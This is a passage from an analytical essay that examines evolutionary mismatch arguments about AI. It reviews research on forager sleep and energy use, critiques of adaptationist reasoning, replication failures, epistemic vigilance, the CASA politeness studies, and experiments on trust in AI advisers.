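*Natural Sleep and Its Seasonal Variations in Three Pre-industrial Societies* (Yetish, Kaplan and colleagues, 2015) tested the claim with wrist devices that recorded the movement of Hadza, Tsimane and San people living without electricity. They slept an average of between 5.7 and 7.1 hours a night, near the low end for industrial societies. They fell asleep more than three hours after sunset and seldom napped.

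Other sleep researchers objected that three peoples near the tropics could not represent all past humans. They pointed to a traditional community in Argentina whose members slept longer than those peoples did, but slept up to an hour less when they had electric light. Comparisons within one culture don't all agree. *Comparison between an African town and a neighbouring village* (2017) found that people in the town slept later but not less.

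Samson and McKinnon (2025), in *Are humans facing a sleep epidemic or enlightenment*, combined 54 studies of 5,101 people. After adjusting for age and sex, they estimated that people in industrial societies sleep about 45 minutes longer than people in non-industrial ones. People in industrial societies also sleep for 88% of their time in bed, compared with 74% in non-industrial ones. Samson and McKinnon think this is because industrial bedrooms are safe and stay at a steady temperature. If so, a new environment improved sleep. Only three of the populations in the analysis were foragers, so the estimate for foragers is uncertain.

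A different mismatch claim about sleep has better support. Samson and McKinnon also compared how regular and pronounced people's daily cycles of rest and activity were. On an index from 0 to 1, non-industrial people averaged 0.70 and industrial people 0.63. The proposed cause is that people indoors get less daylight and feel less of the daily change in temperature, so being indoors may weaken their body clocks even though it helps them sleep. Yetish and colleagues had also found a difference in this direction. Only about 2% of the San and Tsimane they interviewed had trouble sleeping more than once a year, compared with chronic insomnia in 10–30% of people in industrial societies. But neither group had a word for insomnia, and the interviewers had to explain the idea before asking about it.

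### How much energy foragers burn

The other claim is that foragers burn far more energy each day than office workers. The usual explanation of obesity depends partly on this claim, since it says that people eat more and move less than their ancestors did.

In *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (2012), Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues checked this by giving 30 Hadza adults water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. Both leave the body in water, but the oxygen also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide. Researchers can use the difference between the two rates to work out how much carbon dioxide a person produces, and from that how much energy they burn. The Hadza were active. The men walked about 11 km a day and the women nearly 6. Yet the men burned 2,649 kilocalories a day, while Western men burned 3,053. Westerners are much heavier, and after adjusting for body size, Pontzer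 and colleagues found that the two groups burned about the same, contrary to what the theory predicted. The samples were large enough to detect a difference of around 4% in women and 8% in men. Bolivian farming women did burn more than either Hadza or Western women, so the way people live can affect how much energy they burn.

*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) largely confirmed the result in a much larger sample of 4,213 adults from 34 populations, from foragers to city dwellers in rich countries. Adjusted for body size, total energy use was about 6% lower at the most developed end of the range than at the least developed. Differences in energy use could account for at most about a tenth of the extra body fat that comes with economic development. McGrosky and colleagues attribute most of the rest to diet, though they measured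 each population at only one time and had detailed dietary data for few of them.

Researchers still disagree about why active foragers don't burn more energy. One theory is that the body compensates for exercise by using less energy on other things, such as immune activity. But *Physical activity is directly associated with total energy expenditure* (2025) found that total energy use rose linearly with activity, with no sign of compensation. If that is right, the Hadza findings need another explanation.

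The same difference in activity thus has good support as a cause of heart disease but rather poor support as a cause of obesity, which would have been hard to guess from the general idea that modern people sit too much. Someone arguing by analogy from medicine to AI can choose heart disease, where the mismatch claim held up, or foragers' sleep, where it didn't. No one could have predicted which claim would hold up from how convincing each sounded beforehand.

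### Applying the criteria to AI

The first criterion can't be applied to AI unchanged. Heart disease occurs both in cities and among foragers, so researchers can compare the rates. Being misled by a chatbot can only happen where there are chatbots, so researchers would have to compare rates of a condition that people can have with or without them, such as loneliness or false beliefs about medicine. There is also no population matched to AI. People in a village without internet access have never used chatbots, but that doesn't mean they are adapted to them, and they will also differ from chatbot users in income, schooling and much else.

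The nearest substitute for Hall's trial is an experiment that varies one cue at a time in a chatbot's answers, as Maynard suggests doing with hedges and hesitations. Some answers should be true and some false, so that researchers can see whether a confident tone makes readers worse at telling them apart or just more trusting of both. Putting a human name on some of the answers would show whether people respond to the machine as they would to a person, which most mismatch arguments assume. Comparing a whole chatbot with a whole human adviser would leave it unclear which feature mattered, as Hall's trial did.

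Dose-response evidence can also help, as long as researchers set the dose. People who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day may be lonelier than people who talk to it for ten minutes because they were lonelier to begin with. Randomly assigning the amount of use removes this problem. A human version of Tinbergen's experiment would also vary the dose. If people's response to a chatbot's flattery peaks at the level a kind friend might offer, then drops because they find it cloying, the flattery isn't a supernormal stimulus.

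Outside the laboratory, researchers can use differences in exposure that people did not choose. Companies often release a tool to some customers before others, as the freelancing platform did with its cover-letter writer. If the timing is unrelated to how well the customers were already doing, comparing those with and without the tool is close to an experiment. The comparison can show that AI caused a change, but not that an evolved response was responsible. Comparing people who grew up with chatbots to people who didn't would help show whether it was.

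The timing of a prediction also matters. The claim about sleep could be proved wrong because it included a specific prediction, that foragers would sleep longer, and they didn't. Samson and McKinnon went further by registering their initial hypothesis and predictions in advance, which stops researchers from adjusting a prediction to fit the results. Registration is more important for mismatch claims about AI than for most claims, because evolutionary reasoning can be used to predict either too much trust in a humanlike machine or too little.

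A useful prediction must also distinguish mismatch from inexperience. New users will make mistakes in either case, but mistakes caused by inexperience should become rarer as users get feedback, while many of those caused by a mismatch that learning can't correct should persist.

### Why mechanism is the hardest part

Psychological claims have some trouble meeting each of the three criteria. For the first, Hoogland and Ploeger cite a comparison of women in Nigeria and North America that found depression least common in rural Nigeria and most common in the urban United States. They warn that people may express depression differently in different cultures. This makes depression rates hard to compare, a problem that doesn't arise with cholesterol.

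The second criterion is easier, because researchers can change one part of a person's life and see what happens. Hoogland and Ploeger point to randomised trials in which exercise, better diet or help with sleep reduced depression. They count these trials as support for evolutionary mismatch, but that seems too generous. The trials are good evidence that the treatments work, but a treatment can relieve depression without restoring anything from the environment people evolved in, as antidepressants can.

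Attempts to measure mismatch directly run into a similar difficulty. In *Mind the gap*, O, Aspden and colleagues (2024) note that little research has directly tested whether mismatch contributes to behaviour that affects health and wellbeing. They built a 36-item questionnaire on how far a person's life departs from ancestral conditions, covering diet, exercise, relationships and social media. In a pilot, 15 people judged whether each of 89 candidate items captured how "natural" someone's surroundings were, and 88 of the items fell short of the researchers' standard. The researchers decided that the concept was too abstract for people without training in it, and judged the items by their clarity instead. Scores on the finished scale correlated with physical and mental health. But diet, exercise and friendship would presumably affect health whatever the human past had been like, so we can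 learn little about evolution from the correlation.

Mechanism is the hardest criterion to meet, because for a psychological claim it has two parts. The first is that a certain cue now changes a certain judgement, by a route that experiments can trace. The second is that selection favoured responding to that cue because of what it used to indicate. Researchers could establish the second part for APOL1 because they had a gene with marks of selection, a parasite and a molecule that kills the parasite. Nobody has comparable evidence for trust in fluent speakers or fondness for an attentive listener, and these responses probably depend on many genes as well as on upbringing. Critics of evolutionary psychology have long made this point.

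The part of a mismatch claim about the present is more useful for judging a chatbot's dangers, and it is also the part researchers can test. Knowing where a habit came from would mainly help predict how hard it is to change, and only roughly. For example, the taste for sugar is about as well established as an evolved preference can be, yet many people learn to drink coffee without sugar.

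## How adaptationist reasoning goes wrong

Imagining how a trait might have benefited our ancestors is much easier than showing that selection favoured it for that reason. Critics use "adaptationism" to mean explaining traits as adaptations, especially without testing other explanations. A "just-so story" is their term for an evolutionary explanation that fits the known facts but has not been tested against alternatives. Mismatch arguments about AI are open to this criticism and several related ones, which defenders of evolutionary psychology have answered with varying success.

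### Stories without a test

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, by the biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979), begins with the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Where rounded arches meet at right angles under a dome, they leave tapering triangular spaces called spandrels. The architect could not rest a dome on arches without creating these spaces. The artists then filled each one with a mosaic of an evangelist, which fits so well that a visitor might think the space was made for it. A trait that is now useful can likewise be a by-product of something else.

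(One of their targets was E. O. Wilson. He had endorsed the anthropologist Michael Harner's theory that the Aztecs sacrificed people because they were short of meat, and used it to illustrate an inherited human disposition to eat meat. Gould and Lewontin reply that only privileged Aztecs, who had enough meat anyway, ate the victims, and then only the limbs.)

Gould and Lewontin's best example concerns bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the real male was out looking for food. He did this once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the model and, less fiercely, his own mate. Later he attacked the model less and his mate hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a male has most to fear from a rival before there are eggs, because afterwards it is too late for the rival to father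 them. Gould and Lewontin point out that the male may simply have recognised the same dummy. Barash didn't test this by showing a male the model for the first time after the eggs had appeared.

Another team repeated the study with a closely related species, and the males never attacked their mates. The team suggested that replacement mates were scarce in their species and plentiful in Barash's, rather than concluding that his explanation was wrong. They said both results were consistent with evolutionary theory, and presumed that the results of any careful study would be too. Gould and Lewontin ask what good a theory is if it "cannot fail in careful study".

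Lim and colleagues tell the same kind of story about why people treat chatbots as if they had minds. They suggest that the habit comes from a bias that kept ancestors safe, since someone who imagined that a tiger was planning an attack would stay away from it. They may be right, but people also spend their lives talking to beings with minds, and they may carry the habit over to anything that answers in sentences. Seeing a mind in a chatbot would then be a by-product of ordinary conversation. Lim and colleagues mention that people apply familiar social habits to new things, but they present this as another function of the bias, not as a rival explanation.

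An experiment could test whether the tendency is a defence against danger or a habit of conversation. A defence should be stronger when people feel threatened, while a habit of conversation should depend mostly on how well the machine talks.

Gould and Lewontin accepted that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, and a by-product explanation can be just as untested as an adaptive one. Defenders of adaptationism have therefore tried to specify what evidence would decide between the two. Andrews, Gangestad and Matthews (2002), answering critics of an earlier article, discuss how homology (similarity between species that comes from a shared ancestor) and molecular genetics can help distinguish adaptations from exaptations, traits that acquired their present use after evolving for some other reason. They also address the charge that adaptationists accept hypotheses too quickly,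 and modify some of their own claims in response.

Whether a trait is an adaptation or a by-product matters less to someone worried about AI than to biologists, because a by-product can mislead people just as badly.

### Guesses about the ancestral environment

Lim and colleagues describe human ancestors as living in "small, egalitarian, and kin-based nomadic tribes" on the African savannah. They also say selection favoured a preference for tall, strong and dominant leaders. *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* (Maung 2024) discusses a theory of depression in which ancestors lived in small hierarchical groups, where low mood stopped people from picking fights with those above them.

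Descriptions of our ancestors as equals and as ranked don't flatly contradict each other, since a band of near-equals can have a leader and different bands may have lived differently. But together they let a writer explain the same reaction using either past. Suppose office workers become anxious when their employer starts using software to rank them. A writer who assumes their ancestors were equals can say that their minds can't handle the novelty of constant ranking, while one who assumes their ancestors had ranks can say that the workers feel an old fear of losing their place.

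The idea that people treat AI as a dangerous stranger also depends on how our ancestors dealt with strangers. Yong and colleagues say that people lived in relatively isolated tribes and that meetings with outsiders were rare and potentially dangerous, so wariness would have been useful. If neighbouring groups often traded or intermarried, interest in strangers might have been just as useful. Maung argues that researchers know too little about past conditions to calculate how much a given mental trait would have helped people.

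A mismatch argument may need only one fact about the past, and some facts are certain, such as that until recently only people could hold a conversation. Uncertainty about the size or politics of ancestral bands doesn't weaken an argument that relies only on that fact. But the argument from fluency also assumes that fluent speakers usually knew their subject, which is less certain because smooth-talking liars are presumably about as old as language.

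### Subrena Smith's matching problem

In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, the philosopher Subrena Smith (2019) makes a more radical objection. Even if researchers could describe the ancestral environment perfectly, they would still have to show that a mechanism in people's minds today is the same one that selection favoured then. Smith calls this the matching problem and concludes that evolutionary psychology, as its practitioners currently understand it, is impossible.

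*Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), her summary of the argument for ProSocial World, sets three conditions. Researchers must show that selection favoured an ancestral mechanism for doing what the present one does. They must also show that the present mechanism does this because it descends from the ancestral one. Finally, they must work out which ancestral mechanism corresponds to which present one. Resemblance is not enough, because similar experiences can produce similar minds in people who inherited nothing specific for the purpose.

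Reading is the standard example of a trait that can be mistaken for an adaptation. Literate people have a region of the cortex associated with recognising written words, but it develops because children grow up surrounded by text. Writing is less than 6,000 years old, as Maung notes, which is too short a time for selection to have produced the region. A reply to Smith, also on ProSocial World, agrees and adds that if everyone had become literate and forgotten that anyone had ever been illiterate, psychologists might well have taken reading for an adaptation.

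Trust in smooth prose bears directly on AI, because much of what people get from chatbots is text. This trust can't be an adaptation to prose, but it might be an ancient response to fluent speech that carries over to the page. Or readers may have learned it from textbooks and newspapers, where polished writing had usually been edited and drew on some knowledge of the subject. Choosing between these explanations requires solving a matching problem, which nobody has done.

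Evolutionary psychologists often try to infer ancestral mechanisms from the problems our ancestors faced. They reason, for example, that because predators were a problem, there must be a mechanism for evading them. Smith objects that any such problem divides into smaller ones, such as noticing the animal, recognising it and deciding which way to run, and that these divide again. "Judging whom to believe" could equally be counted as one ancestral problem or twenty, so the number of mechanisms a researcher infers depends on how finely they describe the problem.

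The reply on ProSocial World agrees with most of Smith's premises but not with her conclusion. Smith accepts that the blink reflex is an adaptation for protecting the eye, partly because all mammals and birds have it. So comparison between species can solve the matching problem, and evolutionary psychologists have already used it to study attachment, spatial memory, social learning and the expression of emotion. The reply adds that scientists judge a hypothesis by how well it explains the evidence as a whole, just as Smith accepts the account of blinking without having been shown the genes for it.

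The reply also concedes that evolutionary psychologists probably make too little use of such comparisons, and that traits found only in humans are harder to study. Its main example is language. Maung adds that even where other apes have comparable behaviour, it often varies between communities of the same species, and that humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago.

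"Impossible" therefore seems too strong, but the reply supports some claims about AI more than others. People's fondness for whoever responds attentively may be related to attachment in other mammals, which researchers can study. People also judge a speaker's knowledge by how smoothly they speak, but no other animal does this, so researchers have no comparable behavior to study.

Maung applies the matching problem to mental illness, where mismatch is only one of several evolutionary explanations. Suppose the translator who was lying awake loses her job to software and becomes depressed. Some evolutionary psychiatrists would say that a mechanism for recovering from loss has broken down. Randolph Nesse has proposed that low mood once stopped people from abandoning a struggling project for a riskier one, and that it does harm now because modern projects, such as careers, are huge and hard to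 replace. Others think that brooding is still useful because it keeps a person's attention on a problem until they find a way out. Only Nesse's explanation involves a mismatch, but all three fit what a doctor would see. Maung argues that researchers cannot find out which one describes the ancestral mechanism correctly.

He contrasts this with cognitive-behavioural theory, which also refers to things nobody can observe directly, but which makes the testable prediction that changing certain thoughts will change certain feelings. Part of Nesse's account could also be tested. If it matters that careers are hard to replace, translators with a second trade should recover sooner. A positive result would be useful, but it would be little evidence about foragers.

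### Predicting both trust and distrust

Lim and colleagues predict that people will distrust humanlike AI as an outsider. They cite an experiment in which people were more hostile to robots on an opposing team than to humans on an opposing team, and gave the robots more blasts of unpleasant noise. But they also discuss users of the companion chatbot Replika, who treated it much as they would a romantic partner although they knew it was a commercial product. The framework can therefore explain wariness and infatuation equally well. Making the AI more humanlike wouldn't help to decide between them, since it would become more convincing both as an outsider and as a romantic partner.

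Other explanations in the paper can also fit opposite outcomes. Attractive alternatives weaken people's commitment to their partners, but people in strong relationships protect their commitment by thinking less of the alternatives. Novel technology confuses evolved minds, but general intelligence may have evolved to solve novel problems. Mismatch can therefore explain why people cope badly with AI, if they do, and general intelligence can explain why they cope well.

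It is hard to name a result that would count against a framework this flexible. If people reacted to a warm, talkative chatbot exactly as they react to a spreadsheet, both predictions would be wrong. But almost any emotional reaction would fit, and a result should not change anyone's estimate of AI risk if the opposite result would also have fit the theory.

A theory can reasonably predict opposite things if it also predicts when each will happen. The theory of tides, for example, predicts both high and low water, and when to expect them. Lim and colleagues have what they need to make this kind of prediction. They say that people respond differently to the same information depending on which motive is active. For instance, a news story about a murder activates self-protection, while a social rejection activates the wish to affiliate.

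The missing premise would be that whichever motive is active determines whether people treat a chatbot as a threat or as company. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read about a murder, experience a mild rejection or do a neutral task before they all talk to the same chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people who read about the murder should trust the chatbot less, and people who were rejected should trust it more. If the groups didn't differ, or differed in the opposite direction, the premise would be false and the framework would again give no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

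The researchers would also need to check separately that the story and the rejection had worked, perhaps by measuring how people responded to a human stranger. Otherwise a defender could plausibly blame any failure on a weak prompt, since psychologists have had trouble replicating many effects of brief prompts like these.

Team membership could also supply the extra premise. Lim and colleagues cite research in which people competed less with robots on their own team than with humans on the other team, and infer that distrust should fall if people come to regard an AI as one of their own. This prediction is definite and could turn out to be false, but anyone who has noticed that people favour their own side would make it without considering the ancestral environment.

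### Findings that did not replicate

Lim and colleagues argue that attractive AI-generated images could make people less satisfied with their partners, based partly on an experiment that Douglas Kenrick and colleagues published in 1989. According to Slate (2016), Kenrick told participants that he was studying judgements of controversial art. He showed them either abstract paintings or nude centrefolds from *Playboy* or *Playgirl*, then asked about their partners. Men who had seen the centrefolds reported less attraction and devotion to their partners, while women were unaffected. Kenrick proposed that the pictures led men to overestimate the number and quality of their options, and that women had evolved to pay less attention to looks.

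*Perhaps Porn Doesn't Make Men Fall Out of Love After All* (Luntz, 2017) reports that the experiment became a textbook finding, although it involved only 63 men. Nobody published a close replication for 27 years. Then Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues ran three, with ten times as many participants as the original. Slate describes an online version in which 223 people saw recent centrefolds, as Kenrick had advised. Balzarini told Dolan (2017), of the news site PsyPost, that men "did not report being less attracted to or in love with their partner". Pooling the new data with the original did not restore the effect. She noted that the original effect was fairly large and the sample small, and small samples can easily exaggerate an effect.

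Kenrick reviewed the replication paper for the journal and called it one of the cleaner failures to replicate. He suggested that the online participants might have been in cafés and suppressing their reactions, or might have grown jaded from taking part in so many studies. Or pornography might have become so common that one more picture made no difference: "Maybe the damage has been done." These explanations look a little like the bluebird team's way of saving the theory, but they are easier to test, because someone could repeat the experiment in a laboratory with men who rarely see such pictures.

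A later experiment got a different result. Dolan (2025), in *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure*, reports on a study by Alicia McLean in which 144 adults in relationships each watched half an hour of one of three pirate films, one of them pornographic. Heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable than those who saw the others. Nobody else showed the effect. But about two-thirds of the participants were women, so there were at most about 50 men, or about 16 per film, and not all of them were heterosexual. A difference in such a small subgroup could easily be due to chance, and it can't outweigh three much larger replications.

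Besides the centrefolds, Lim and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment in which men who saw ten photographs of attractive women's faces reported less commitment to their partners. Their claim about AI images could still be true, but it has lost one of its main pieces of evidence.

They also draw on the paradox of choice, the idea that too many options leave people less able to choose and less happy with what they get. On a dating app, someone more attractive always seems to be one swipe away. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, in which shoppers who saw a display of 24 jams were much less likely to buy one than shoppers who saw six.

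In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on choice overload, with 5,036 participants. The average effect was virtually zero, but results varied widely between experiments. In 2015 Alexander Chernev and colleagues tried to explain the variation, using 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that large selections cause trouble under certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want.

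People on a dating app probably do compare complicated options without clear preferences, so Lim and colleagues may be right about this case. But someone choosing an insurance policy does the same. That comparison is what makes the choice hard, and it isn't obvious that having a mind that evolved to expect a few dozen potential mates adds to the difficulty.

Many findings outside evolutionary psychology have also failed to replicate, so the problem isn't unique to the field. But an evolutionary explanation can make a weak result more persuasive by making it seem expected. Slate raises the possibility that Kenrick's finding was a false positive that became a standard finding because it fit existing theory so well.

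### Counting only the harms

Yong and colleagues attribute many modern troubles to mismatch, including allergies, short sight, obesity, chronic anxiety, loneliness and very low fertility. They acknowledge that vehicles, supermarkets and the internet solved real problems, but say that prolonged use of such things creates new ones. They give much less space to things that were also absent from the ancestral environment but that most people handle without great distress, such as reading, bicycles, telephones and paper money.

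A list of harms means little unless we know how many novelties it came from. Six bad outcomes out of eight novelties would be alarming, but six out of a thousand would be fairly reassuring. Some novelties also have both harms and benefits. Modern hygiene may disturb the immune system, but as Yong and colleagues note, it also lowers the risk of infectious disease.

Selective counting is especially easy with AI, because one person may use the same chatbot for dozens of purposes. In one afternoon, a man might get a good translation, a working spreadsheet formula and unwarranted praise for his novel. If anyone writes about him, it will probably be in an article about flattery. Lim and colleagues also count benefits, citing a study in which incels (men who identify themselves as unable to find a sexual partner) became better at socialising after interacting with AI.

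People who worry about mismatch have two good answers to this criticism. Harms differ in size, so a single disastrous novelty could outweigh hundreds of convenient ones. People also tend to abandon or redesign whatever suits them badly, so the technologies still in use suit people better than novelties usually do. To correct for this second problem, a count would have to choose novelties by a rule that ignores how they turned out. For example, it might include every device that reached a tenth of households in some country during the twentieth century, even those people later threw away.

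### Finding hypotheses and confirming them

The philosopher Edouard Machery distinguishes between using evolution to find hypotheses and using it to confirm them. A researcher looking for hypotheses can start from a problem our ancestors faced and ask what mental trait would have helped, or start from a trait and ask what it might have been for. Neither method needs to be reliable, as long as someone tests the resulting hypotheses. The story about the tiger may justify running an experiment on chatbots, though it gives little reason to be confident of the result beforehand.

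Researchers have confirmed some predictions that they reached in this way. In *Experimentally Inducing Disgust Reduces Desire for Short-Term Mating*, Al-Shawaf, Lewis and colleagues (2018) started from earlier evidence that people who are more interested in casual sex feel less sexual disgust. They predicted that making people feel disgust would reduce their interest in casual sex, and their experiments, the first on 341 people, supported this. The prediction was new, but someone who had never heard of natural selection might have made it too.

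A less obvious prediction is that men are more likely than women to find a partner's sexual infidelity more distressing than emotional infidelity. The usual reasoning is that a man risks raising another man's child, while a woman risks losing her partner's support. A 2004 study by Todd Shackelford and colleagues found this difference in both younger and older people. *Sex Differences in Distress From Infidelity* reports four replications with 1,952 participants, combined with the original data. The difference persisted in younger people, though it was smaller than before, but disappeared in older people. The result is mixed, but it shows that an evolutionary prediction can fail when studied carefully. Gould and Lewontin doubted that the predictions they examined could fail in this way.

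Lim and colleagues' framework is most useful for finding hypotheses. An engineer who measures only how often a chatbot answers correctly might never think to ask whether its users have become less patient with their spouses.

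## Whether people can learn what evolution did not prepare them for

People learn throughout their lives whom to trust, and one influential theory treats this ability as itself an adaptation. Writers who make mismatch arguments often assume that people's defences change slowly because genes do. If people can also learn which machines to trust, adaptive lag matters much less than these writers suppose.

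### Why people may be hard to fool

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues set out the theory of epistemic vigilance in 2010. They argued that listeners judge both the source of a claim (whether the speaker knows the subject and means well) and its content (whether it fits what the listeners already believe).

In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Mercier explained that communication lasts only if both sides gain from it on average. If listeners had lost more from lies than they gained from the truth, they would have evolved to stop listening. Chimpanzees are close to this. They usually ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. Humans accept far more from others, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it. He therefore thinks that people's ancestors were more like chimpanzees and that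 people became more open as they got better at checking, rather than starting out gullible and slowly becoming suspicious.

This reasoning is about the past, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that people now hear from countless strangers, some of whom have researched persuasion as thoroughly as food scientists have researched crisps. Mercier agreed that there is a mismatch but thought it fairly mild. He estimated that even most overweight people, surrounded by cheap and tempting food, miss their calorie target by only about 10%. (An error of that size can still do a lot of harm if people make it every day for years.) He takes a similar view of information. People who refuse vaccines or think an election was stolen have usually heard the correct account and rejected it, so he considers too much distrust a bigger problem than too much trust.

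Mercier said he was not worried about AI, though he said he knew little about language models. His main argument was that attention is scarce. The internet already has more articles than anyone can read, so another thousand would persuade nobody. He also argued that people believe a photograph in a newspaper because the newspaper's reputation would suffer if it were fake, not because photographs are hard to fake. He expects the same reliance on reputation to protect people from fake video.

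In an interview from about the start of 2024, Mercier conceded that a philosopher like Peter Singer would persuade many more readers if he could answer each reader's objections in person. Mercier couldn't see how anyone would do this on a large scale, because people don't have the time. His concession seems more important now that a chatbot can answer each user's objections. Users also give the chatbot their attention because they came with a question of their own.

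Kubsch objects to Mercier that a fluent model, unlike a fluent person, has no reputation to lose. The objection extends to other ways of judging a source. Listeners can ask what a human informant stands to gain, how often that person has been right and where the information came from. A chatbot's answer draws on more sources than the model can name, and any fabricated reference in it looks just like a real one. Kubsch suggests that readers compensate by imagining a speaker who fits the tone of the text. Readers who think of science as technical and settled will imagine an expert, while readers from a community that scientists have harmed may imagine someone they should distrust. Both groups risk judging the imagined speaker without examining the claim.

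Kubsch did not test this theory. It also seems too pessimistic about people who have used the same chatbot for a year, since they have had a chance to see how often it is right. Researchers can measure whether they learn from that.

### Defences that people learn

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people learn about how others try to influence them. A child who reads "only two left" in a shop may believe that stock is low, while an adult who recognises the sales tactic may trust the shop less. Friestad and Wright argued that people build up this knowledge over their lives, partly by talking to others, and that a culture's knowledge of persuasion also changes. A tactic that worked on one generation can therefore fail on the next without any genetic change.

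The biologist Kevin Laland and the psychologist Gillian Brown made a broader argument in 2006, based on niche construction, the process by which organisms change their own surroundings. Humans do this more than any other species. Their changes mostly make their surroundings suit them better, and when one causes trouble, they often make another to correct it. For example, people have not evolved to use computers, but designers have made computers easier to use by replacing typed commands with icons that users can point at. Laland and Brown concluded that adaptive lag is probably smaller than many evolutionary psychologists assume.

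This argument is weaker when the people who build an environment are not the ones who live in it. Casino designers also fit their machines closely to the human mind, but for the casino's benefit. Mercier himself accepts that gambling machines manipulate some people, through mental mechanisms other than the ones that evaluate what people are told. A company has reasons to make its chatbot both easy to use and hard to stop using, so it is only mildly reassuring that people design chatbots for other people.

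### The politeness experiment

One mismatch claim about machines is old enough for researchers to have checked whether people adapted. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people automatically treat computers and television like real people and places. They reasoned that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people had no need to evolve a way of telling the difference. They thought people could override the response with effort, but would find this hard to keep up. They wrote that "thinking will not make it go away", and reported the response in every group they had tested, including technology experts.

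One of their tests used a rule of manners. People give kinder answers when a mayor asks how he is doing than when a pollster asks about him. Reeves and Nass invited 22 daily computer users to learn 20 facts about Americans from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. The computer then gave a test, marked it, and told every participant that it had done a great job. Half the participants rated the computer's performance on that same computer, and half on another one across the room.

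Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent". Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if they were being polite. Afterwards, all the participants said they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer. In a follow-up, people who rated the computer on paper also gave it lower ratings than those who rated it on the computer itself. Reeves and Nass then found that people were no more polite to computers that spoke than to computers that used text. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports versions of these experiments with 30 people using text and 30 using voice.

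Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the text experiment with 132 young adults in the Netherlands. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", Nass and his colleagues' name for the theory.) She followed the published scripts closely, including the rule that the computer must never call itself "I". In the original study, people who used the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, and people who used a different one gave 4.5. In the replication, both groups averaged 5.7, and their answers varied about equally.

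Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people have got used to computers. In the early 1990s even daily users mostly wrote documents and email, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them. She argues that later studies found social responses to machines that were new at the time, such as a talking car navigation system in 2005, but not to familiar ones. However, she classified the machines as new or familiar after the studies' results were known, and the classification is debatable. She counts a text-based chatbot from 2003 as familiar and a robot from 2016 as new.

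Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence of habituation. Heyselaar cites one in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable each time. But the chatbot predated ChatGPT, so they may just have got bored with its conversation.

Another possibility is that the original effect was never as large as it seemed. With about ten people in each group, only a very large difference could be statistically significant, and the published one was about one and a half standard deviations. Heyselaar's sample gave her an 80% chance of detecting a difference a third that size. Her result is strong evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but people could still be slightly polite.

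People's beliefs about computers may also have changed. Heyselaar points out that her participants may have assumed that all computers share data over the internet, and so been polite whichever computer they answered on. The averages are consistent with this, because nearly all the change since the 1990s was among people who answered on a different computer, whose ratings rose from 4.5 to 5.7. Having some participants answer on paper would have helped to test this, since few people would expect the computer to receive those answers. Heyselaar left out the original study's paper condition because people might answer differently on paper for other reasons.

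If people got used to computers, or were never very polite to them, Reeves and Nass were wrong to expect the response to last. What they said about the past was true, and their mistake would have been to infer from it that people couldn't learn to respond differently. Their prediction holds only if Heyselaar's participants were being polite to both computers.

Machines that hold a conversation might bring the effect back. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts, but does not show, that people will respond socially to language models, which are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. Reeves and Nass found that a voice made no difference, which is some reason to doubt that stronger cues matter. There is also evidence that people treat machines somewhat differently from people. Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*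 used a structured text conversation to challenge the idea that people interact with machines as they do with each other. In *One size fits all?*, participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards other humans.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) suggest in *Building a stronger CASA* that people may develop separate social habits for dealing with machines. Someone who types "please" to a chatbot could be following one of these habits without mistaking the chatbot for a person. If this is right, people have learned something about machines even when they behave socially towards them.

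### Learning with and without feedback

Trust matters more than politeness for most worries about AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI adviser is. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and did no better than guessing, getting about half wrong. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false.

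The adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong on the first four questions, depending on the condition. It always disagreed with the student's original answer on the fifth. Students saw the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment but not in another. The table shows the percentage who adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
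|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. With feedback, they learned to trust the unreliable adviser less, though 61% still followed it on the fifth question. That looks high, but the question was one of those they had felt least sure about, and Jones and colleagues calculated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

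A further experiment used questions that students had answered correctly and were on average 95% sure about. Some students, chosen at random, received feedback. On the final question, the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had conversations and got feedback, 67% gave in to an adviser with a perfect record, and 21% gave in to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

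Students generally trusted the adviser from the start and lost trust when they saw it make mistakes. This fits an earlier finding, which Kubsch cites, that people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unwarranted.

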